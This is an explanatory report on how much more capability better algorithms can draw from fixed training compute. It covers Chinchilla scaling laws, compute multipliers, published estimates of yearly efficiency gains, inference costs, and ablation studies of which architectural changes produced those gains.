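# How much more intelligence better algorithms could draw from the same compute, and what limits them

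## What it means to get more intelligence from the same compute

Compute is the arithmetic that a computer performs to build or run an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Developers can make a system more capable by using more compute, or by finding better algorithms and training data that get more from the same compute. The second approach is called algorithmic progress, or software progress. Nobody knows how far it can go, but its limits affect how capable AI could become on existing computers.

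Amounts of compute are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. DeepMind's language model Chinchilla, trained in 2022, took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A saving of 3 OOMs would cut that by a factor of 1,000.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of the fall came from cheaper chips and part from algorithms that needed fewer operations. Only the second part counts as getting more from the same compute, so compute is measured in FLOP rather than dollars.

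### Training a model and running it

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so processing a token costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training needs a further pass through the model, in which the computer works out how to adjust each parameter so that the right token becomes more likely. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla, count this backward pass as twice the work of the forward one. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

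C ≈ 6ND

Training compute, C, is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When Hoffmann and colleagues counted every operation for six models, this estimate was within about 10% of the full count for each one.

Running compute, or inference compute, is the compute a finished model uses to answer. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Each token it writes takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so training used about as much compute as writing 4.2 trillion tokens. Training and inference compute can partly replace each other. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers often does better than one that answers at once, so two systems with equal training compute may differ widely in how much compute they use to answer. Most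 research on algorithmic progress counts only training compute.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training covers everything afterwards, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that developers mainly scaled up pretraining from 2020 to 2023, and that reinforcement learning for step-by-step reasoning became a new focus in 2024. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model acquires much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute.

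### The scaling law

More pretraining compute brings better predictions, at a rate regular enough to write down as a formula. The quantity in the formula is the loss. To find it, take some text that the model has not seen, look up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the logarithm, flip the sign and average. Lower is better, and a model that was always certain and always right would score zero. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this scaling law:

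L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. A/N^α is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. E is the irreducible loss, which remains when both penalties have gone to zero. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, the inherent unpredictability of language. For example, many words could sensibly follow "she opened the", and no reader, however skilled, can know which one the writer chose.

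The constants in the original paper were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and refitted the formula. They traced the error mostly to a fitting program that had stopped too early, which one of the original authors confirmed. Their values are E = 1.82 (previously 1.69), A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. An E of 1.82 means that even a perfect predictor would give the right token a geometric-mean probability of about 16%.

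The formula also determines how best to divide a fixed budget between parameters and tokens. Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer who doubles the parameters must halve the tokens. The loss is lowest where α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β, because a small shift in either direction would not lower it further. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). As α and β are nearly equal, both powers are close to one half, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with scale. That ratio is about 20, which practitioners call the Chinchilla rule. For example, a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP calls for roughly 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens.

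Earlier advice, from 2020, was to put most of any extra compute into making the model larger. With ten times the compute, the model was to be 5.5 times larger but trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Gopher, an older DeepMind model, followed that approach and used about the same training compute as Chinchilla. The penalties and losses in this table come from putting the two models' sizes into the corrected formula. MMLU is an exam-style test in 57 subjects.

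| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| Size penalty | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Data penalty | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Gopher had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla, trained with the same compute budget, beat it on nearly every test that Hoffmann and colleagues tried. Chinchilla is also a quarter of the size, so it takes much less compute to run. Some details of the training procedure differed between the two models, so the split of compute between parameters and text may not explain all of the improvement.

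The rule gives the lowest training loss for a fixed amount of training compute, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, but does not account for the compute needed to run the model afterward. Developers who expect many users therefore train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, giving up some training efficiency to save compute when the model runs.

### Compute multipliers and effective compute

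Suppose a laboratory once needed 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model of a certain ability and, with new methods, needs only 10²⁴. The new methods have a compute multiplier of 10. If the laboratory uses 10²⁵ FLOP with the new methods, it gets a model that the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match. The research group Epoch AI defines effective compute as physical training compute times the gain in efficiency, so the laboratory's effective compute in that case is 10²⁶ FLOP.

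Amodei says companies put such savings entirely into smarter models because more intelligent systems are so valuable. He describes small multipliers of about 1.2 as frequent, with medium ones of about 2 appearing sometimes and very large ones of about 10 once in a while. If their effects are independent, the multipliers compound, so about thirteen small ones give a tenfold gain.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculated the multiplier from switching to the Chinchilla rule. It took the 2020 scaling law, found the lowest loss it allowed at each compute budget, and worked out how much compute the Chinchilla law needed to reach the same loss. The multiplier was 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, and 4 at the scale of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from Google. A multiplier therefore depends on the level of compute as well as the idea, a point that Forethought's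 *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes about efficiency trends in general.

Effective compute usually refers to a training run that nobody carried out. In the example, no one trained a model on 10²⁶ FLOP with the old methods. Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, describes the common workaround, which is to train a family of models with the old methods on different amounts of compute and extrapolate.

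### Less compute, or more ability

The question of how much more efficient AI can become could mean how far compute can fall at a fixed level of ability, or how far ability can rise with a fixed amount of compute. Pilz and colleagues call the fall in compute the access effect, because cheaper training lets more people reach a given level of ability, and the rise in ability the performance effect.

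On a graph of ability against training compute, where each step along the bottom is a tenfold increase in compute, better methods move the curve to the left. The horizontal distance between the old and new curves is the reduction in compute needed for the same ability, and the vertical distance is the gain in ability from the same compute. If both curves were straight and parallel, either distance would determine the other. Epoch AI also uses this graph, but calls it oversimplified.

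Improvements in performance shrink as a system approaches the best possible score. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, as Pilz and colleagues note, so better algorithms can hardly make them more accurate, though they can still reduce the compute needed. Next-token prediction has a similar limit because the loss cannot fall below E, which is 1.82 with the corrected constants. Each tenfold increase in effective compute removes about a third of the gap between the current loss and E. At Chinchilla's budget, new methods with a multiplier of 10 would lower the loss from 1.97 to 1.92, and a multiplier of 1,000 would lower it to 1.86. A developer could instead use the thousandfold gain to reach a loss of 1.97 with a thousandth of the compute.

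The effective limit is the point beyond which no feasible algorithm gets noticeably more ability from a given amount of compute. Current algorithms may not be equally far from this limit at small and large compute budgets. Even if we found that an earlier leading model could be trained with 4 OOMs less compute, we still wouldn't know how much ability better algorithms could get from today's largest budgets.

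Scher makes a related distinction between catch-up progress, in which developers reach an existing level of ability with less compute, and progress at the frontier. Catch-up is easier to measure because the models that use less compute already exist and have test scores. It may also be faster, because once one model has an ability, it can generate training data for smaller ones, and rival developers know it can be done.

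Distillation, which uses a larger model to train a smaller one, can make efficiency gains look larger than they are. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, the larger language model BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. If only DistilBERT's own training counts, that is a more than 30-fold gain in compute efficiency. But DistilBERT depended on BERT, and training both took 103% of the compute that BERT took alone. Epoch AI explains that researchers typically count only the small model's training, so leaving out the larger model's compute shows up as a gain in efficiency. Synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, can distort the figures in the same way.

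Distillation saves compute for anyone who already has the larger model, and if that model helps to train a hundred small ones, its training compute, split among them, adds little to each. But this saving is poor evidence about progress at the frontier. A developer whose largest run took 10²⁵ FLOP can distil the result into a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and can do the same at every level of ability already reached, without getting any new ability from a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP.

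### What stands in for intelligence

Holding ability fixed requires a way to tell when two models are equally able, but intelligence has no agreed unit. Loss is the most exact proxy because it changes smoothly and follows a known law. However, it measures prediction, and a small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in what models can do. For example, Gopher and Chinchilla differ by about 0.03 in predicted loss and by 7.6 points on MMLU.

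Benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, come closer to what people care about. Their trouble is range. A hard benchmark gives every weak model a score near zero, an easy one gives every strong model a score near 100%, and most go from one state to the other within months or years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into a single scale to get round this. Their model assumes that

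score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100% and s is the benchmark's steepness. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With s at 1, a model one unit above scores 73% and a model two units above scores 88%. Given enough models that have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks (the paper used 179 models and 38 benchmarks), a computer can work backwards from the scores to every capability and every difficulty at once.

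The public version is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. Its scores are only meaningful relative to each other. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, and there is no maximum. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot capture everything a model can do. For example, Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images.

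*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a deeper objection to such a scale. It ranks models fairly reliably, but the distances between them depend on the choice of S-curve, and other curves would fit the scores about as well. Measures with natural units also have problems. One such measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. If those minutes measured capability directly, that one version step would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined.

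Compute multipliers avoid part of this problem. To show that new methods reach the same score with a tenth of the compute, a researcher has to be able to tell when two models perform equally well, but doesn't have to know how much intelligence separates one score from another. That is a good reason to express the remaining room for improvement in OOMs of compute. The choice of test still matters, because a change that helps mainly with coding will have a larger multiplier on a coding benchmark than on loss. Developers can also optimise for particular benchmarks, as Epoch AI acknowledges of its index, so part of any multiplier measured on a benchmark may reflect that optimisation rather than greater intelligence.

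## How fast AI has become more compute-efficient

According to published estimates, the training compute that language models need to reach a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 20 each year. Because these gains compound, six years at 3× a year reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 700, or nearly 3 OOMs, while six years at 10× a year reduce it by a factor of a million. Some researchers estimate the rate by tracking the smallest amount of compute that has reached a chosen score, and others by fitting an equation that links ability, compute and date across many models.

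### Tracking the least compute that reaches a fixed score

In the simpler method, a researcher picks a test score and collects the models that have reached it and whose training compute is known. They then discard every model that used more compute than an earlier one, plot the rest by date, and fit a line to the logarithm of their compute. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score.

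In 2020, Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI measured how much less compute newer image-recognition networks needed to match AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of ImageNet photographs. They trained open-source versions of later designs and recorded how much compute each took to reach that accuracy. GoogLeNet (2014) needed 4.3 times less than AlexNet, MobileNet (April 2017) 11 times less, ShuffleNet (July 2017) 21 times less, and EfficientNet (May 2019) 44 times less. A 44-fold reduction over seven years is about 1.7× a year.

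Progress was uneven. ShuffleNet came only 11 weeks after MobileNet, and a line through those two points alone would show the compute needed falling about 20× a year. Such jumps average out over seven years, but many later estimates for language models cover much shorter periods.

Hernandez and Brown found faster progress on other tasks. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat a three-year-old system at translating English into French with 61 times less compute, a gain of roughly 4× a year. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, matched its predecessor AlphaGo Zero at Go with 8 times less compute after one year. They warned that they had few data points on few tasks and did not know how far the trends would apply to other tasks. They also counted only the compute for the final training run, not for the search for a good design. And because their measurement starts with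 AlexNet, it leaves out the ideas that made AlexNet possible, which may have reduced the compute needed for its performance from an infeasible amount to a merely large one.

Since benchmarks for language models go out of date quickly, Ho and colleagues used their combined capability scale, on which the first version of GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They divided it into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide and looked within each band for models that used less compute than any before them. In the ten bands with enough data, the compute needed for a given capability fell by between 2× and 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. The estimate was 300× a year for the band from 1.3 to 1.6, but 10× for the band from 1.4 to 1.7. These estimates are mostly noise, since moving the band by a tenth of a unit can change the result thirtyfold, and Ho and colleagues use them only as a check on their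 main estimate.

Scher's 2025 post on catch-up progress also relies on this method. Epoch AI lists the post's median estimate as 16× a year and its overall guess as 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Both figures are well below the 60× in the post's title.

### Fitting ability, compute and date together

The other method uses every model in the dataset, not only the record-setters. It assumes a formula for how ability depends on compute and the quality of the algorithms, then finds the rate of algorithmic improvement that best fits the data.

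Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that the compute needed to reach a fixed image-recognition accuracy on ImageNet halved every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Tadepalli (2026) reports this estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an economic study that collects several such estimates. Halving every 9 months means that compute efficiency grew 2.5× a year, with an interval of 1.4× to 8×. Hernandez and Brown's slower estimate of 1.7× a year falls within that interval.

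*Algorithmic progress in language models*, from 2024, used 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. In outline, it took a scaling law like Chinchilla's and let better methods act as extra parameters and extra text:

L = E + A/(N × g^t)^α + B/(D × h^t)^β

Here t is the number of years since a starting date, and g and h are the factors by which methods improve the use of parameters and text each year. If g were 1.5, a model with a billion parameters would predict as well as one with 1.5 billion had the year before. Since training compute is about 6ND, the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of g × h each year. The fit found that this compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The widely used figure of about 3× a year comes from this estimate. With updated data the central estimate stayed the same, but the interval widened to between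 1.5× and 64× a year.

Statistical models of this kind have trouble separating compute from time. Newer models generally have better methods and more compute, so either could explain why they are more capable. Ho and colleagues dealt with this by comparing models within a family, where the developer used the same methods and data at several sizes. Their equation is:

C = k log F + b

C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The value of b is constant within a family of models, so the differences between those models can be used to estimate k. Three families from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1) had enough data for this. Each had four models, and the average k was 0.168. At that value, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

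With k known, Ho and colleagues subtracted k log F from each model's capability to find its b. Among the most capable models at each date, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 units a year. A developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute to gain 0.297 units through compute alone, which gives the main estimate of 6× a year.

The answer depends heavily on k, because k sits in the denominator of an exponent. If b still rose by 0.297 a year, a k of 0.20, as in LLaMA 2, would give 4.4×, and a k of 0.12, as in LLaMA 3.1, would give about 12×. Ho and colleagues could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 was so different. They also tried other ways of analysing the data:

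| Analysis | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from the three LLaMA families (main estimate) | 6× | 1–50× |
| The same, with distilled models included | 5× | not combined |
| k from all models at once | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Least compute within each capability band | 10× | 2–400× |

Estimating k from all models at once probably makes progress look too slow. Models with more compute tend to be newer and use better methods, so the estimate of k includes some of the benefit of those methods. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but the approach uses far more models than the twelve in the LLaMA families.

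Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured ability by time horizon instead. Epoch AI lists their estimate as 3× a year, with a 95% interval from 2× to 40×. Tadepalli reports that they credit 46% of the growth in time horizon to algorithmic progress and the rest to compute. In Ho and colleagues' data, the frontier advanced 0.55 units a year, and 0.297 of those units, or 54%, came from better methods. The two studies roughly agree on the share of AI's progress that came from better methods, even though one yearly rate is double the other.

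| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, OpenAI | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5× | 1.4–8× (95%) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Scher | Mostly pretraining | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 1–50× (across families) |
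| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is noise from small samples. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to 5¹², or 244 million, a year, which is implausible. Chance differences between models also distort any line fitted to three or four of them, though less severely. Epoch AI cites one fitted line that implied a 30,000-fold fall a year.

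The compute figures are uncertain as well. The leading companies seldom publish how much compute a model took, so the datasets rely on outsiders' estimates. Suppose these estimates are right for models at the start of a three-year period but three times too high for models at the end. The true gain over the period would be three times the measured one, and a measured rate of 6× a year should be nearly 9×.

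A less obvious problem is the assumption that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, who led both *Algorithmic progress in language models* and the benchmark study, made this assumption and now calls it clearly false. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, a statistical model will attribute some of the methods' effect to compute and underestimate the rate of algorithmic progress. If laboratories with little compute have the better methods, it will overestimate the rate. Parker Whitfill has argued that the bias could be large in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's estimates. Comparing models within a family avoids the problem when estimating k, but the result then depends on which families are chosen, as LLaMA 3.1 shows.

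All these calculations also assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which was not true of the switch to the Chinchilla rule. If savings generally grow with scale, some of the measured progress came from companies building larger models.

Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers train for the tests by comparing benchmarks on which leading companies had published scores with benchmarks on which none had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier. Random divisions of the benchmarks often gave differences nearly as large, so the result was not statistically significant. That is mildly reassuring, but the test could not detect training that raises scores on both groups without making models more useful outside benchmarks.

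For recent models, the biggest problem with estimating progress from pretraining loss is that it misses gains from post-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which does not affect pretraining loss, as Anthropic's chief science officer notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). An estimate based on loss would therefore show almost no progress between these two models.

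Benchmark scores do include the benefits of post-training, but they can overstate efficiency. If a dataset lists only a model's pretraining compute, the extra ability from reinforcement learning appears to have required no compute. Companies have published too little about post-training compute for anyone to fit a reliable trend, though Epoch AI lists a few rough figures. Ho and Berg (2025) found that early models trained for step-by-step reasoning were roughly 10× more compute-efficient on tests of science and mathematics. Anthropic has informally estimated a gain of 3× a year from post-training, without explaining its method. Ho and Berg's figure comes from a single change in how developers train models, so adding it to a yearly trend would require an estimate of how often such changes happen.

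Ho's best guess in 2026 is that efficiency improves by about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, counting all training compute, including post-training. He adds that his estimate might change from one day to the next. It is a judgement based on the studies in the table, two of which he led, rather than a new measurement.

Ho offers one comparison that avoids most of the statistics. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU. From the scores of other GPT models, he estimated how much more compute the older methods would have needed to match it, and found that efficiency improved 2× to 5× a year. Even this may overstate progress at the frontier, if some of gpt-oss-20b's ability comes from distillation.

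Ho also finds his figure of 10× a year hard to reconcile with how models are built. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its methods should be about a million times more efficient. The two designs do not look different enough to explain such a large gain. Better training data might account for much of the gap. Ho also thinks progress may have sped up recently, in which case the rate would have been lower for most of those six years.

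The evidence that compute efficiency improves at least 2× a year is fairly good, since quite different methods and datasets all support it. The evidence for 10× is much weaker because it depends on recent models, for which the compute figures are poorest and post-training matters most. Any change of pace would also show up in these models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, though a falling loss can reflect more compute as well as better methods.

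### The cost of running a model

The compute needed to run a model at a given level of ability has fallen too, though not necessarily at the same rate, because developers can use more compute in training to make a model that needs less to run.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated this trend in *The Price of Progress* (2025) by tracking the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. After adjusting for better hardware, they found that the price fell by a factor of 3.22 a year, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75, as Tadepalli reports.

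Open-weight models suit this purpose because many companies can offer the same model, and competition should keep the price fairly close to the cost of running it. But prices can also fall without any improvement in algorithms, if these companies accept lower profits or keep their chips busier. The data also cover only one test and a small number of models between April 2024 and November 2025, so 3× a year is a rough figure for one kind of task.

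Tadepalli combined this result with three estimates based on training and got about 2.5× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×. The combined figure is lower partly because one of the three estimates, 1.09× a year, counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale. Tadepalli wanted to know whether AI systems doing AI research could keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. For that question, the compute needed to run a model matters more than the compute needed to train it, because it determines how many AI researchers the chips can support.

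The record is longer for image recognition. Hernandez and Brown found that ShuffleNet, which came five years after AlexNet, matched its accuracy with 18 times less compute to run. That is an improvement of about 1.8× a year, close to the 1.7× a year they found for training.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year while compute capacity had grown 2.6×. Agent capacity per unit of compute therefore grew about 1.8×. This figure does not adjust for ability, so if the newer agents are also more capable, the improvement at a fixed level of ability was larger.

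### Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some took considerably less. He said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses for training, and that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms rather than from compute alone, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He later clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

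10²⁶ FLOP is about 170 times the compute used to train Chinchilla in 2022. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed that level. If the estimate is right, several Claude models advanced the frontier in 2026 with less training compute than a competitor had used the year before.

This fits with rapid algorithmic progress but doesn't give a rate. McCandlish set an upper bound for most of the models and gave no figures for individual ones. To calculate a yearly multiplier, a researcher would need to know how much compute a particular Claude model took and how much older methods would have needed to match it.

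"Most" also allows for exceptions, which may include the strongest models. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scale of AI training, says that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too. Nesov had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but now thinks that several of them took less than 10²⁶. Even someone who follows the subject closely was therefore off by at least a factor of three, and errors that large could distort the published trends.

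Nesov observes that the statement also does not specify the precision of the arithmetic, and chips can do many more operations per second when each one uses fewer digits. It is unclear how much distillation contributed. Nesov suspects that Claude Opus 4.8 may partly be a distillation of Mythos 5.

McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than other developers do, though he cannot see the other developers' figures. If he is right, the assumption that all laboratories use the same methods is wrong for one of the companies that most affect the estimates.

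The figure of 10²⁶ FLOP also has legal significance. McCandlish said that Anthropic had treated it as a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, a California law on large AI developers. Since June 2026 the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ instead, because the higher one could miss capable models. How long a threshold stays useful depends on how fast algorithms improve. If efficiency rises 10× a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ after one year, while at 3× a year that reduction would take about two years.

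A company can need a lot of compute even if its final training run is small. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That money also pays for serving customers and for experiments to find better training methods. No estimate of training efficiency includes the compute used in those experiments.

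## Which changes produced the gains

The statistical fit in *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies that language models became about 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023, but it doesn't show which inventions contributed. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct that gain by training small models with and without the main inventions of the period. Most saved little compute. Two inventions, whose savings grow with the size of the training run, account for most of the gain the researchers could reconstruct.

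### Small changes tested one at a time

In an ablation, a researcher removes one part of a system to see how much worse the system performs without it. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | What the component does | Compute multiplier |
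|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer, not after | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser, not plain gradient descent | Decides how far to adjust each parameter | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding, not sinusoidal | Gives the model the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation, not GeLU | Shapes the output of units within a layer | 1.17× |
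| RMSNorm, not LayerNorm | Normalises with a simpler formula | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change the size of the adjustments during training | under 1.05× |

These gains overlap. Multiplying the separate results for activation, normalisation, position encoding and schedule predicts a combined saving of 3.55×, but when Gundlach and colleagues restored the old versions of all four at once, the difference was only 1.33×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts were built for a different engine. The combined gain from Amodei's frequent small multipliers of 1.2 may therefore be much smaller than their product if laboratories measure each one separately.

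The papers that introduced these components generally reported larger savings than either later papers or Gundlach and colleagues did. No one has worked out an upper limit on the gains from better architectures or optimisers. But replacing a component yields its gain only once, and the next gain has to come from a still better component.

Gundlach and colleagues used published results for changes that are hard to test on tiny models. They estimated a gain of about 2× from mixture-of-experts, and cited a study in which poor tokenisation (the division of text into tokens) raised training costs by 68%. At small scale, all the changes they measured or took from other papers gave a combined gain of less than 100×, far below 22,000×.

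### Two scaling curves with different slopes

Before the Transformer appeared in 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. A Transformer can look back at each earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs on the same kind of web text at a range of sizes, with Transformers of up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer was 6.3 times as compute-efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

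A difference in slope between two scaling curves explains why the advantage grows. Suppose that the part of the loss above the irreducible level E shrinks as a power of compute, and does so faster for the Transformer:

LSTM: L − E = a / C^p

Transformer: L − E = b / C^q

The compute multiplier, M, is the compute that the LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with C, divided by C. Setting the two losses equal gives

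M = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

If the slopes p and q are equal, the exponent on C is zero and the multiplier is the same at every scale. If q is larger than p, the multiplier grows with compute, so the improvement is scale-dependent.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted p = 0.067 and q = 0.093, which makes the multiplier grow as C^0.39. The two measured advantages give a similar exponent of about 0.42, since the advantage rose about 4.1-fold while compute rose 30-fold. Extrapolating from 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP with the 0.42 exponent gives an advantage of about 14,000× at 10²³ FLOP, while the fitted curves give about 8,000×. An early version of the paper estimated that all changes since the LSTM gave a gain of 21,400× at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 10,700× without mixture-of-experts. The three figures are close because they all extrapolate the same trends.

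Those lines extend far beyond the data, since the Transformer runs stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM runs below 10¹⁷. Anson Ho of Epoch AI objects that the study extrapolates across five orders of magnitude, and the gap is even larger for the LSTM. If a Transformer trained with 10²³ FLOP has an advantage of 14,000×, an LSTM would need 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match it, about ten orders of magnitude more than any LSTM in the experiment used. If LSTMs stopped improving before they matched the Transformer, no amount of compute would let them catch up, and the multiplier would be infinite.

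The other large scale-dependent change was the switch to the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its value by assuming that the Chinchilla scaling law is correct and working out how much compute the 2020 rule wasted. The two rules are about equally efficient near 10²⁰ FLOP, but the Chinchilla rule is nearly 10 times as efficient at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. That figure uses the original Chinchilla constants, and the corrected ones give only about 5 times. A developer who already divides compute optimally can gain nothing more from this kind of change.

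In the current version of the paper, the move from LSTMs to Transformers contributes 352× at the scale of leading models in 2023, and the Chinchilla rule contributes 3.7×. All the changes together give 3,360×. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms, and by that measure these two changes account for 88% of the total. The remaining 12% is a factor of about 2.6, mostly from mixture-of-experts. Their total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000×, and better data, better tokenisation or many small inventions that they did not test could make up the difference.

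The 88% share is more reliable than the total. An earlier version of the paper had a total of 6,930×, twice the current one, but a share of 89%. Gundlach and colleagues also made the difference between the two slopes a quarter larger or smaller while holding the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, but the same two changes always accounted for most of it.

Both figures could still be wrong if the LSTMs were badly tuned. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for large Transformers but have spent very little time on large LSTMs. Plain gradient descent long seemed unsuitable for Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap. Similar work on LSTMs might make their curve steeper.

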